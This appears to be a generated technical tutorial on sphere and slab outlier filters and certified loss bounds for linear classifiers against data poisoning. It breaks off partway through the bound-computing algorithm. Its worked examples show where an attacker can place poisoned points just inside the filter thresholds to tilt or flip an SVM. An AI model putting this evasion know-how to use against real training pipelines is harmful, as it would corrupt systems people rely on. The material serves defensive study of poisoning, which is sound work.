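# Sphere and Slab Outlier Filters and Certified Loss Bounds for Linear Models Trained on Poisoned Data

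## Data poisoning and linear classifiers

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds false examples to a machine-learning system's training data, and the trained model makes mistakes it would not otherwise make. Attackers often have the opportunity to do this, because spam filters learn from mail that strangers send and review classifiers learn from text that anyone with an account can post. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also warns that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public data sets that developers use to train models.

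An obvious defense against data poisoning is to clean the training set before using it, which researchers call data sanitization. Two simple filters use the centroid of each class, which is the average of its points. A sphere filter discards points far from their class centroid in any direction, and a slab filter discards points far from it along the line that joins the two centroids. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to compute an approximate upper bound on the harm that any attacker can do to a linear classifier trained on data filtered this way. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that pass the filters and raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data. This result is consistent with the earlier bounds, which were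 not low for the spam data.

### The classifier and its loss

A two-class classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, that describe an item, and returns a label, +1 or −1. For an e-mail, the features might be word counts and the label +1 might mean spam. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds the products and returns the sign of the total. If x is the list of features and θ the list of weights, the total is θ·x.

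Training means choosing θ from examples whose labels are known. Counting mistakes would be the natural way to score a candidate θ, but that count moves in jumps and is hard to minimise, so learners usually minimise a smoother substitute. The one that matters here is the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

Here y is the true label, so y θ·x is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. A point with y θ·x = 2 has zero loss. A point at 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 even though the classifier gets it right, because it lies too close to the boundary, and a point at −1 has a loss of 2. Since every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, the average hinge loss over a set of points is at least the fraction misclassified. Any upper bound on the average loss is therefore also an upper bound on the error rate. However, the loss grows without limit as a misclassified point moves farther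 from the boundary, and attackers exploit this weakness when they poison the data.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) picks the θ that minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + average hinge loss on the training points.

The first term is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The defender sets its strength, λ. Koh and colleagues use this form, while Steinhardt and colleagues limit the norm of θ to a fixed radius ρ, which constrains the weights in much the same way.

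Two measures of success apply to the finished model. Test loss is its average hinge loss on fresh, clean data, and test error is the share of fresh points it misclassifies. The defender cares about test error but can only compute losses on the data at hand, and regularisation connects the two. Steinhardt and colleagues invoke a standard result from learning theory: with probability 1 − δ, the clean training loss and the test loss differ, for every permitted θ at once, by no more than

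ρR(√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))),

where n is the number of clean points and R is the length of the longest possible feature vector. If ρ is small enough, an attacker cannot produce a model that looks good on the clean training data and fails on fresh data. The guarantee is fairly loose on small data sets, though. No model can bring the hinge loss of even one point to zero unless ρR is at least 1, so at 95% confidence the permitted gap is at least 0.028 with 13,007 training points and at least 0.076 with 1,800.

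### What the attacker may do

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean training points. The attacker sees them and adds εn poisoned points, choosing both their features and labels. The defender then filters the combined set and trains on what remains. The poisoning budget, ε, is the ratio of poisoned points to clean ones. At ε = 0.03, the attacker can add 750 fake reviews to a set of 25,000 clean ones. At ε = 0.3, about 23% of the combined set is poisoned.

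The attacker may add points but may not alter or delete clean ones. Most systems take in new data all the time, whereas changing stored records requires breaking into the system. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, had made the same argument about malware. Online repositories and decoy machines collect malware samples for training, and an attacker can leave some there.

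The attacker aims to raise the overall error on ordinary test data. Steinhardt and colleagues call this an indiscriminate attack, a term they take from the taxonomy in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). NIST classifies it as availability poisoning. The most similar attack in ordinary computer security is denial of service, which makes a service useless to everyone. Trying to get one particular message blocked or one particular image misclassified is a different problem.

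In this model, the attacker knows all the clean training data, the filter and the training procedure. In the 2018 experiments, the attacker also sees the test set. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders assume it because secrecy is a poor foundation for security and a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer a system. Biggio and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker without the training data can collect a substitute sample from the same source. Moreover, an upper bound on the loss that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, whereas a defense that worked against a poorly informed attacker may have worked only because the attacker knew so little.

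The threat model is somewhat pessimistic. For example, it lets the attacker control labels, but where users decide what counts as spam, a sender cannot be sure that a message will enter the training set under the wrong label. In other respects, the assumed attacker is weaker than some in the literature. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, let the attacker change the features of existing points, and a bound on the harm from added points does not cover that case.

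### One point against a hundred

A small example shows why a defender cannot simply train on everything. The clean data are 100 points with a single feature, half at +2 with label +1 and half at −2 with label −1. The classifier has one weight θ and no constant term. Each clean point has hinge loss max(0, 1 − 2θ), so the smallest weight with zero loss is θ = 0.5, which classifies all 100 points correctly.

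Now the attacker adds one point at −250 with label +1. It costs max(0, 1 + 250θ), which is 126 at the old weight.

| Weight θ | Loss on 100 clean points | Loss on the poisoned point | Total | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 126 | 126 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | undecided |
| −0.004 | 100.8 | 0 | 100.8 | 100 |

The total loss is lowest at θ = −0.004, where the weight has changed sign and the classifier gets every clean point wrong. Between 0.5 and −0.004, lowering θ raises the clean loss by 200 per unit and reduces the poisoned point's loss by 250 per unit, so the total keeps falling until the poisoned point's loss reaches zero.

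By the same arithmetic, a single poisoned point flips the classifier once it lies beyond −200, and k points at −r flip it when k times r exceeds 200. Twenty points at −11 therefore flip it, as does one at −250. The attacker's budget limits k, and a distance filter limits r. Any sensible filter would catch the point at −250, which lies 252 away from the centroid of the clean positive points. The twenty points at −11 are harder to catch, and much of what follows concerns how close to the clean data an attacker can stay and still do damage.

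Regularisation does not help the defender here. For any λ up to 4, the best weight is still 0.5 without the poisoned point and −0.004 with it. Koh and colleagues report that stronger regularisation can make a model easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. Adding a constant term helps somewhat, because the best model then predicts +1 for every point and gets only half the clean points wrong. A second poisoned point at +250 with label −1 brings back the complete reversal.

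Those counts match a theorem in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015), which shows that the smallest training set that teaches an SVM a given decision boundary has one example if the SVM has no constant term and two if it has one. The teacher in that paper writes the entire training set, however, so there is no clean data to outweigh. In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) studied an attacker who tampers with a limited number of existing points in each class. They proved that linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, including SVMs, tolerate less tampering than the best linear method could. Steinhardt and colleagues cite both papers for their remark that a single poisoned point can sometimes change a model arbitrarily. Neither paper studies quite the same setting as theirs, but the example above does, and the remark holds there.

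On real data the damage from one point is smaller but still large. Biggio and colleagues trained SVMs to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, 4 from 0), using 100 images each time. In the runs they display, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training sets were tiny and the results varied considerably between runs, so these figures are weak evidence of how one point would affect a classifier trained on thousands of examples.

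### Filters and attacks before 2017

Sanitization began in network security. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) applied it to anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. The researchers split about 500 hours of recorded traffic into slices of a few hours, trained a small model on each slice, and removed from the training set any packet that too many models classified as abnormal. The average detection rate rose fivefold.

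The method assumes that any particular attack appears in only a few time slices and leaves most of the models untouched. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged that an attack lasting the whole training period would violate this assumption. To address this, they proposed that several sites exchange models of abnormal traffic.

Also in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, by sending it messages stuffed with ordinary words. Once trained on those messages as spam, SpamBayes began to classify legitimate mail as spam too. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most people. As with the point at −250, the messages' size made up for their small number. At 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages combined.

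Nelson and colleagues proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each message, compares the two filters on other mail, and rejects the message if including it clearly makes the filter worse. In a first trial, it caught all of these dictionary attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against messages aimed at a single future e-mail, because testing on old mail doesn't reveal harm to mail that hasn't arrived yet.

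Meanwhile, researchers developed attacks with little regard for filters. Biggio and colleagues flipped the label of a training image, then moved the image step by step in the direction that most increased the SVM's loss on held-out data. With a linear SVM, moving the image farther away keeps increasing the loss, so they stopped the search when the image was too far from the rest of the data. This limit kept the search finite, but no defender inspected the resulting image.

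Mei and Zhu generalised the problem by writing the attack as one optimisation inside another: the attacker chooses the data, knowing that the learner will then fit the best model to it. They penalise the attacker for large changes, partly so that the attack avoids notice. This penalty only roughly approximates a filter with a definite threshold, and their learner does not account for possible tampering. They left defences to future work, apart from suggesting that analysts inspect the kinds of points their attacks tend to alter.

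The omission mattered because a defender who tested a filter only against existing attacks would have been too confident in it. When Koh and colleagues later ran existing attacks against common filters, none of the attacks they tried evaded them. Researchers still study attacks without defenses. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, compares poisoning attacks on logistic regression, linear SVMs and random forests, and leaves stronger defenses for future work.

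### The four data sets

The 2017 loss bounds and the 2018 attacks concern the same four binary classification problems. The sizes and errors below come from Koh and colleagues. Clean error is the test error of an SVM trained without poison, with λ chosen by validation. The last column gives the number of poisoned points in a 3% budget.

| Data set | Task | Training points | Features | Clean error | Poisoned points at ε = 0.03 |
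|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | 390 |
| Dogfish | photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 54 |
| Enron | spam or legitimate e-mail | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 124 |
| IMDB | favourable or unfavourable film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 750 |

The 2017 paper prints 5,166 for the number of features in Enron.

The input format restricts the attacker more in some datasets than in others. MNIST-1-7 features are pixel brightnesses and must lie between 0 and 1. Dogfish features are the outputs of a neural network applied to the photograph, and both papers let them take any real value. Enron and IMDB features are word counts, so a poisoned point must consist of non-negative integers, but it doesn't have to correspond to readable text. Koh and colleagues assume there is too much data to inspect by hand, and in their experiments they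 count a list of word counts that matches no grammatical sentence as a valid attack.

The ratio of training points to features varies even more. MNIST-1-7 has more than sixteen points for every feature. Dogfish and Enron have slightly fewer points than features, which gives an attacker some chance to exploit overfitting. IMDB has more than three features for every review.

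## Setting up the sphere and slab filters

Both filters compare a training point with the centroid of the class that its label names. Split into its parts, the procedure that Koh and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Compute the centroid of each class.
2. Score every point by how far it lies from the centroid of its own class.
3. Choose a threshold for each class.
4. Discard every point whose score exceeds the threshold.
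5. Train the classifier on the points that remain.

The feasible set contains every labelled point that would survive step 4, whether or not it occurs in the data. These are the points an attacker may add. The input format narrows the set further, for example by requiring word counts to be whole numbers.

Distances depend on units, so a feature with values up to 1,000 will outweigh one with values up to 1. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, centred each data set on its mean and scaled the features to lie between −1 and 1. Fixing the scaling before any untrusted data arrive is safer, because an attacker's extreme values would otherwise change it.

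### The two scores

Let μ be the centroid of the point's own class and ν the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point x if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r,

where the left side is ordinary straight-line distance (the L2 norm, hence the name "L2 defense" in the 2018 paper). The slab filter keeps it if

|(x − μ)·(μ − ν)| ≤ s.

Each class has its own r and s. The dot product equals the displacement of x from μ along the line joining the centroids, multiplied by the distance D between the centroids, because the formula doesn't scale μ − ν to length one. The slab filter therefore accepts points between two parallel planes, each s/D from the class centroid. If the centroids were half as far apart, the same s would give a slab twice as wide, so a value of s that works on one data set is little guide to what will work on another.

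Steinhardt and colleagues apply the two filters together, and a point must pass both.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the +1 class has its centroid at (2, 0) and the −1 class at (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 4 for both classes. The centroids are 4 apart, so each class's slab extends s/4 = 1 to either side of its centroid. A +1 point passes the slab filter if its first coordinate is between 1 and 3.

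| Point | Label | Distance from own centroid | Slab score | Sphere (r = 3) | Slab (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | +1 | 3 | 12 | passes | fails |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 4 | passes | passes |
| (2, 50) | +1 | 50 | 0 | fails | passes |
| (1, 2.8) | +1 | 2.97 | 4 | passes | passes |

Some of these points lie exactly on a threshold, so they pass under the 2017 definition, which uses ≤, but would fail under the 2018 definition, which uses a strict inequality.

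The point (−1, 0) lies well inside the −1 class's territory. If it is labelled +1, it is the kind of point that pulls a classifier in the wrong direction. The sphere filter accepts it because the sphere extends past the midpoint between the classes, but the slab filter rejects it. Both filters accept the same point if it is labelled −1. In general, the slab filter stops points from crossing the midpoint whenever s is less than D²/2, which is 8 here, and a defender can easily check this condition. If the classes overlap so much that a reasonable s exceeds D²/2, some mislabelled points on the wrong side of the midpoint will pass.

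The point (2, 50) shows why the slab filter can't work alone. Its slab score is zero, and the score would still be zero at (2, 5,000).

The last point, (1, 2.8), is the troublesome one. It is on the correct side of the midpoint, and its displacement from the centroid is mostly in the second coordinate, where only the sphere limits it, and is nearly as large as the sphere allows. If every clean point sits at its centroid, the smallest weights that give zero hinge loss are (0.5, 0). Once the attacker adds (1, 2.8) with label +1, the smallest such weights are (0.5, 0.18), and the decision boundary tilts by about 20 degrees. The classifier now uses the second feature, even though that feature carries no information about the class in the clean data.

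The slab limits only one direction, so the sphere alone limits the rest. That leaves one direction with two features, 783 with the 784 features of MNIST-1-7, and 89,526 with IMDB's 89,527. The sphere also becomes a weaker limit as the number of features grows. If d features vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, a typical clean point lies about σ√d from its centroid, because small deviations in every feature add up. For 784 features that is 28σ, and the radius has to be about that large or the filter will discard most of the clean data. An attacker can then place a point 28σ from the centroid along a single feature, in which clean points rarely stray beyond 3σ. Real features are correlated, so the exact figure will differ, but the attacker still benefits because the radius must allow for small deviations across many features.

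### True, trusted or fitted centroids

The formulas assume that the defender knows the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues first study an oracle filter, which uses the true centroids. Nobody can deploy such a filter, but it is a useful test because if attacks succeed even against it, they may well succeed against a filter that uses estimated centroids. An oracle filter is one kind of fixed filter, one that the poisoned data cannot change.

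A fitted filter computes the centroids from the clean and poisoned data together. Koh and colleagues use it in their experiments because it needs no extra information. However, the poisoned points can pull the centroids towards themselves, which moves the filter.

A middle option is to compute the centroids from a small set of trusted examples. Wang and colleagues do this with 100 examples for a breast cancer data set, 1,000 for handwritten digits and 5,000 for film reviews. As long as the attacker can't alter the trusted set, this gives a fixed filter that a defender can build in practice.

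The number of trusted examples needed depends on the filter. Let T be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a clean point from its class centroid. The average of m trusted points misses the true centroid by about T/√m, so 100 points per class give an error of about T/10. This has little effect on a sphere filter whose radius is close to T. The slab filter also needs the direction from one centroid to the other, and the errors in the two centroids combine to about T√(2/m). If the centroids are only T/10 apart, 100 points per class give a combined error of 0.14T, which is larger than the distance between them, so the slab's direction will be largely random. Reducing the error to a tenth of that distance would take 20,000 trusted points per class.

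At that size the filter may be unnecessary because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a defender with plenty of trusted data can train on those data alone. They consider it an open question whether a defender can use a small trusted set to defeat attackers without rejecting too many good points that don't resemble it. They also warn that such a defense is especially vulnerable if an attacker gets data into the trusted set.

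Each class should have its own centroid, however the centroids are obtained. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) tested a simpler filter that removes the 5% of points farthest from the mean of the whole training set. It caught none of the poisoned images from either of the two attacks tested. Those attacks planted a hidden trigger and did not aim to raise the overall error, but the filter also ignores labels, which would be a weakness here too. In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, the overall mean is (0, 0), and a point at (−2, 0) is 2 away from it under either label.

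### Where to set the thresholds

Thresholds should also differ between classes. *TOFD* (2026), a defense for networks that several parties train jointly, sets a separate threshold for each class because a global threshold doesn't account for how widely each class is spread. A threshold that suits a tight class will discard many good points from a loose one.

The defender can fix r and s as numbers or choose them by percentile. A percentile is easier to pick because distances in 5,000 dimensions are hard to judge, but it matters which data the percentile comes from. Koh and colleagues discard the highest-scoring 5% of each class in the combined clean and poisoned data, so an attacker can add more points to a class than the filter will remove. About 30% of Enron's 4,137 training e-mails are spam, or roughly 1,241. At ε = 0.03 the attacker has 124 poisoned points and may label all of them spam.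 The filter then removes 5% of the 1,365 points in that class, or 68. Even if it ranked every poisoned point above every clean one, 56 poisoned points would remain.

A threshold set from trusted data, by contrast, doesn't limit how many poisoned points the filter can reject. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) build one outlier detector per class from trusted points and set its threshold at a percentile of those points' scores. The percentile determines roughly what share of genuine points the filter will keep. The defender also doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. Paudice and colleagues criticise an earlier defense for requiring that guess, because a wrong one does considerable harm, especially when there is no attack.

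A quota on the combined data does the same kind of harm. With no poison, the 5% rule removes about 207 genuine Enron e-mails. More elaborate filters have this problem too. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean collections that each came from one source, and 20% from a clean mixture. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another of the same size. If a class contains a large ordinary group and a small unusual one, a centroid filter could easily remove a larger share of the small group, because the centroid will be near the large one.

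Steinhardt and colleagues caution against filters so aggressive that they remove points the classifier needs, and their loss bound assumes the filter keeps those points. Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off between removing poison and keeping clean data for logistic regression in online learning, where the model updates after each new example. With 10% of the stream poisoned, they tried filters that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean examples. The error was usually lowest at 70% or 90%. Tighter filters slowed learning, while looser ones let the poison take effect quickly. Their streams had only 400 or 1,000 examples, so losing an example probably raised the error more than it would in a training set of 25,000. For a large data set, 70% and 90% are starting points in a search for the best setting.

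The two Stanford papers use quite different settings. In 2017 the thresholds were at the 70th percentile of the clean data, and a point had to pass both filters. If each filter alone keeps 70% of the clean points, the pair keeps between 40% and 70%, depending on how much the two sets of rejected points overlap. In 2018 each filter removed 5% of the combined data, and the experiments ran one filter at a time, though an attack counted as successful only if it did well against every filter. Error rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, because some of any difference will come from the looser filters in 2018 and some from better attacks.

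### Three other filters

Koh and colleagues tested three more filters beside the sphere and the slab, each with the same 5% rule.

The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data, including the poison, then discards the points with the highest loss. For a linear model this resembles the slab filter, except that training determines the direction in which to look for outliers. But the poison may already have made that classifier a bad one. In the earlier example with one poisoned point at −250, the classifier has zero loss on that point and a loss of 1.008 on each clean point, so a loss filter would discard clean data and keep the poison.

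The SVD filter takes its name from singular value decomposition, a way of finding the few directions that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. It assumes that clean data lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The defender finds the top k directions of the combined data and scores each point by the length of the part that those directions can't reproduce:

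‖(I − BBᵀ)x‖,

where the columns of B are the k directions and I is the identity matrix. Koh and colleagues use the smallest k that leaves a normalised approximation error of 0.05, measured by squared singular values.

The nearest-neighbour filter scores a point by its distance to its fifth nearest neighbour in the combined data. Because it uses no centroid, it can accept a class that forms several separate clumps, which a sphere handles badly. However, it is designed to detect isolated points, so it can miss poisoned points that are not isolated.

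Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, reversed the nearest-neighbour rule. The attack they studied blends genuine examples of one class and gives the results the other label, so the poisoned points cluster near the mean of the wrong class. Their filter computes each point's average distance to the nearest tenth of the data set and flags the point if that average is too small. With suitable thresholds, this filter and a second one based on distances to the class means both identified the poisoned points perfectly on two image data sets. These scores are weak evidence that the filters would catch an attacker who knows the rule and spaces the points out, because they depend on the threshold and the researchers designed both filters after examining the points that this one attack produces.

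## Computing the loss bound for a fixed filter

Once a defender has chosen the filters, the feasible set is known. Steinhardt and colleagues compute an upper bound on the training loss under any attack that uses points from this set and stays within the budget. Trying out attacks cannot establish such a bound, because a better attack may exist. Their argument requires a fixed filter, and only a weaker version of it works for fitted filters.

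The attacker's problem is too hard to solve directly, because evaluating each possible attack requires training a new model. Replacing the test loss with the training loss makes the problem much easier, because the attacker then maximizes the same quantity that the defender minimizes.

### From test loss to training loss

Write D_c for the n clean points, D_p for the εn poisoned points, θ̂ for the trained model and L(θ; S) for the sum of the hinge losses of θ over a set S. Then

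test loss of θ̂ ≈ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ D_p).

The approximation on the left uses the learning-theory result from the first section, which limits the gap between clean training loss and test loss. In *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari proved that, with high probability, no permitted θ has a test loss that exceeds its training loss by more than the stated term. This one-sided result is enough for an upper bound. It has to cover every θ at once because the attacker sees the clean data first and could steer the learner towards the model whose training loss most understates its test loss.

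For MNIST-1-7 at 95% confidence, the term is about 0.028 × ρR, where ρ is the weight limit and R is the length of the longest possible feature vector. Each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, which guarantees only that R is at most 28. At R = 28 and ρ = 1 the term is 0.79, which would make the ceiling useless. The real R is smaller because images of digits are mostly background, but the defender has to establish its value. A smaller ρ also reduces the term but raises the loss on clean data. One reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues complained that it gave no values for ρ or the algorithm's step size.

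The formula also gives a slightly too small value for the hinge loss. The general theorem that Kakade and colleagues build on multiplies the confidence part of the term by the largest possible loss, which for the hinge loss is 1 + ρR, not ρR. Correcting this adds about 0.011 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.029 for Dogfish.

The inequality on the right holds exactly, because hinge losses are never negative and adding the poisoned points therefore cannot decrease the sum. However, the upper bound now includes the model's loss on the poisoned points, which does not harm the defender. The inequality is tight when the model fits those points well, since their loss is then close to zero, but it can be very loose when the model fits them poorly.

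So far the filter has played no part. With a fixed filter, a poisoned point outside the feasible set F is a wasted point, so it is enough to consider attacks inside F. Steinhardt and colleagues then assume that the defender trains on all the clean data and all the poisoned points. Since the defender picks the θ with the lowest training loss, the highest loss the attacker can force is

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

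This is the minimax loss. It also covers attackers who use less than their full budget, because extra points never reduce the minimum. The total loss is divided by the number of clean points, not the size of the combined set.

A real filter also removes some clean points, which the definition of M does not account for. Steinhardt and colleagues report that training on all points and training only on those that pass the filter seemed to give similar results, but they concede that the second is harder to verify and could in theory hide a weakness. This doubt is serious at their settings, where each filter removes 30% of the clean points, because the learner does not train on those points and M does not bound its loss on them.

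To get a strictly valid ceiling on the clean training error, the defender can compute the ceiling from only the clean points that pass the filter, still dividing by n, and add the fraction of clean points that the filter rejects, since each rejected point can contribute at most one error. This ceiling is at least 30% if the filter rejects 30% of the clean data, but a filter that rejects 2% adds only two percentage points. A defender who wants a proof therefore has a reason to prefer loose thresholds, although these also let the attacker place poisoned points in a larger region.

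### Reversing the order of play

M is still awkward to compute, because the minimum over θ sits inside the maximum over attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order. The learner commits to a θ first, and the attacker then picks the worst points for that θ. Moving second can only help the attacker, so

M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

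and ℓ(θ; x, y) is the hinge loss on one point.

Once θ is fixed, poisoned points no longer influence one another through training, and each adds its own loss to the total. The attacker therefore does best by choosing the feasible point with the highest loss and repeating it εn times.

Every θ gives a valid upper bound U(θ) on the learner's minimum loss, because under any attack that minimum is at most the loss at θ, which is at most U(θ). A poor choice of θ only makes the bound looser. At θ = 0, every point has a loss of 1, so U(0) = 1 + ε for every data set and filter. The best bound is therefore at most 1 + ε, and it gives a nontrivial limit on the error rate only when it is below 1.

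This makes a bound easy to check. Someone who distrusts the software that produced θ can average the clean loss at θ, find the worst feasible loss and add the two. The only dangerous mistake is missing the worst feasible point, which would make the bound too low. Overestimating the worst loss is harmless, so a defender may enlarge the feasible set to make the search easier, for example by allowing fractional word counts.

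The proof that U(θ) is at least M doesn't need a convex loss. Convexity matters because M is defined for a learner that finds the lowest possible training loss, which standard solvers do for a linear SVM to within a small tolerance. (If the learner stops above the minimum, the difference must be added to the upper bound.) With a neural network, an attacker could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, where the loss may be well above M. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore say that their upper bounds are not valid for non-convex losses. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) avoids this problem with a method that computes a set containing every model gradient-based training could reach under a given threat model, then bounds the worst behaviour within that set.

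The L2 penalty that Koh and colleagues use adds the term (1 + ε)(λ/2)‖θ‖² to U(θ). The defender should use the version of U(θ) that matches the learner's objective, because M is computed on the assumption that the learner minimises exactly the quantity in the formula.

### A bound of 0.15 with no harm done

The one-feature data set from the first section, with 50 positive points at +2 and 50 negative points at −2, illustrates the computation. Suppose the filter accepts any point within a distance of 3 from its class centroid, and ε = 0.1, which gives the attacker ten points.

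When θ is positive, the worst feasible point is at −1 with label +1 (its mirror image, at +1 with label −1, is equally bad). Its loss is 1 + θ, so

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + 0.1(1 + θ).

This falls until θ = 0.5 and rises afterwards. Negative weights give higher values, so the lowest ceiling is U(0.5) = 0.15.

Ten poisoned points at −1 with label +1 reach the upper bound exactly. They make the training loss per clean point the same function of θ as above, so the learner picks θ = 0.5 and the training loss is 0.15. The minimax loss M is therefore 0.15, and no method could give a lower upper bound on training loss.

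But the learner would also have chosen θ = 0.5 without any poison, and its clean loss there is zero. All of the 0.15 comes from the ten poisoned points, each of which has a loss of 1.5. The learner leaves them misclassified because lowering θ to fit them would raise the clean loss by 200 per unit and reduce the poisoned loss by only 10. No other ten feasible points would make the poisoned loss fall faster as θ is lowered, so the highest clean loss and error any attacker can cause here are both zero, although the bound allows an error of up to 15%.

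The inequality is tighter when the attack succeeds. If the filter accepted points within 30 of their centroid, the attacker could place ten points at −28 with label +1. Their combined pull of 280 would exceed the clean data's 200, so the learned weight would move to −1/28. Every clean point would then be misclassified, with a loss of 1.07. The poisoned points would have zero loss, so the clean loss would equal the whole training loss, and the lowest upper bound, 1.1, would be only slightly higher.

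A high ceiling can mean either that the data are vulnerable or that the attacker can add points the learner will ignore. Koh and colleagues noticed the same effect when they used the method to generate attacks. At low ε, the method may choose points that the model does not fit, which leaves the clean loss low. They later added a constraint to prevent this. A low ceiling means that no attack can cause a high loss, subject to the assumptions above.

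### Finding the worst feasible point

Most of the work in computing U(θ) lies in the search for the worst point. The hinge loss rises as the margin yθ·x falls, so for each label y the task is to

minimise yθ·x subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r² and |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_{−y})| ≤ s,

where μ_y is the centroid of the class with label y, μ_{−y} is the other centroid, and r and s are the thresholds for class y. Steinhardt and colleagues treat this as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and solve it with general-purpose software. They solve it once for each label and keep the answer with the higher loss.

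If the sphere and the slab are the only constraints, the problem can also be solved exactly without a solver. Let D be the distance between the centroids and h = s/D the half-width of the slab. The vector θ has a component of signed length θ∥ along the line through the centroids and a component θ⊥ perpendicular to it. A feasible point lies at a signed distance a from its centroid along this line, with |a| ≤ h, and at most √(r² − a²) from the centroid perpendicular to the line.

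The attacker wants the margin as low as possible, so the displacement across the line should point directly against yθ⊥ and be as long as the sphere allows. Measured from the margin at the centroid, yθ·μ_y, the total reduction is then

|a| |θ∥| + √(r² − a²) ‖θ⊥‖.

Without the slab, the best choice is |a| = r|θ∥|/‖θ‖. The whole displacement then points directly against yθ and reduces the margin by r‖θ‖. If this value of |a| exceeds h, the slab stops the attacker at |a| = h. The lowest feasible margin is therefore

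- yθ·μ_y − r‖θ‖, if r|θ∥| ≤ h‖θ‖ (the slab makes no difference);
- yθ·μ_y − h|θ∥| − √(r² − h²)‖θ⊥‖, otherwise (the slab binds).

The worst loss for that label is 1 minus this margin, or zero if the margin is above 1. The computation takes a few dot products, even with thousands of features.

In the second formula, the slab filter helps by replacing r with h, which is usually much smaller, but only for the part of θ along the centroid line. The defender therefore gets a low ceiling only if some classifier points almost entirely along that line and still has a low loss on the clean data. If the clean data require large weights in other directions, the ‖θ⊥‖ term raises the ceiling.

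In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, r = 3, h = 1 and every clean point is at its centroid, (2, 0) or (−2, 0). With the sphere alone, the lowest ceiling at ε = 0.1 is again 0.15, at θ = (0.5, 0). Adding the slab raises the worst margin at this θ from −0.5 to 0.5 and lowers the ceiling to 0.05. With both filters, the ceiling is zero at θ = (1, 0), if the norm limit permits that θ, because every feasible point has a margin of at least 1.

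This is consistent with the earlier finding that the point (1, 2.8) tilts the decision boundary by about 20 degrees, because the tilted classifier still gives zero loss at both centroids, where all the clean training points lie. It would misclassify new points far enough from the centroids in the second coordinate, but a data set with such points would also have some in its training data, which would raise the ceiling.

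Requiring each point to be a valid input can only lower the worst loss. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored the pixel limits in their image experiments for simplicity, so the formula above solves the same problem as their quadratic program. For word counts, the exact problem is an integer quadratic program, which can be very slow to solve. Allowing fractional counts keeps the upper bound valid but may loosen it, and the worst points no longer correspond to possible e-mails or reviews.

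The same approach works for other filters and for logistic regression, whose loss also rises as the margin falls. The defender must be able to find the lowest margin in the feasible set efficiently. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest, for example, a language model that screens text, and note that dynamic programming can sometimes search a discrete feasible set.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Every θ gives an upper bound, so the goal is to find a θ that gives a low one. The function U is convex whenever the loss is convex, even if the feasible set is discrete, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Ordinary descent methods can therefore find its minimum. Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper is a variant of regularised dual averaging, which often converges faster than gradient descent when the norm of the weights is bounded.

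The inputs are the clean data, the feasible set, ε, the norm limit ρ and a step size η. The paper uses λ for the divisor written as c below, but this λ is unrelated to regularisation strength.

1. Start with θ = 0, a running total z = 0, a divisor c = 1/η and a ceiling U* = ∞.
2. Find the feasible point with the highest loss at the current θ, and add it to the candidate attack.
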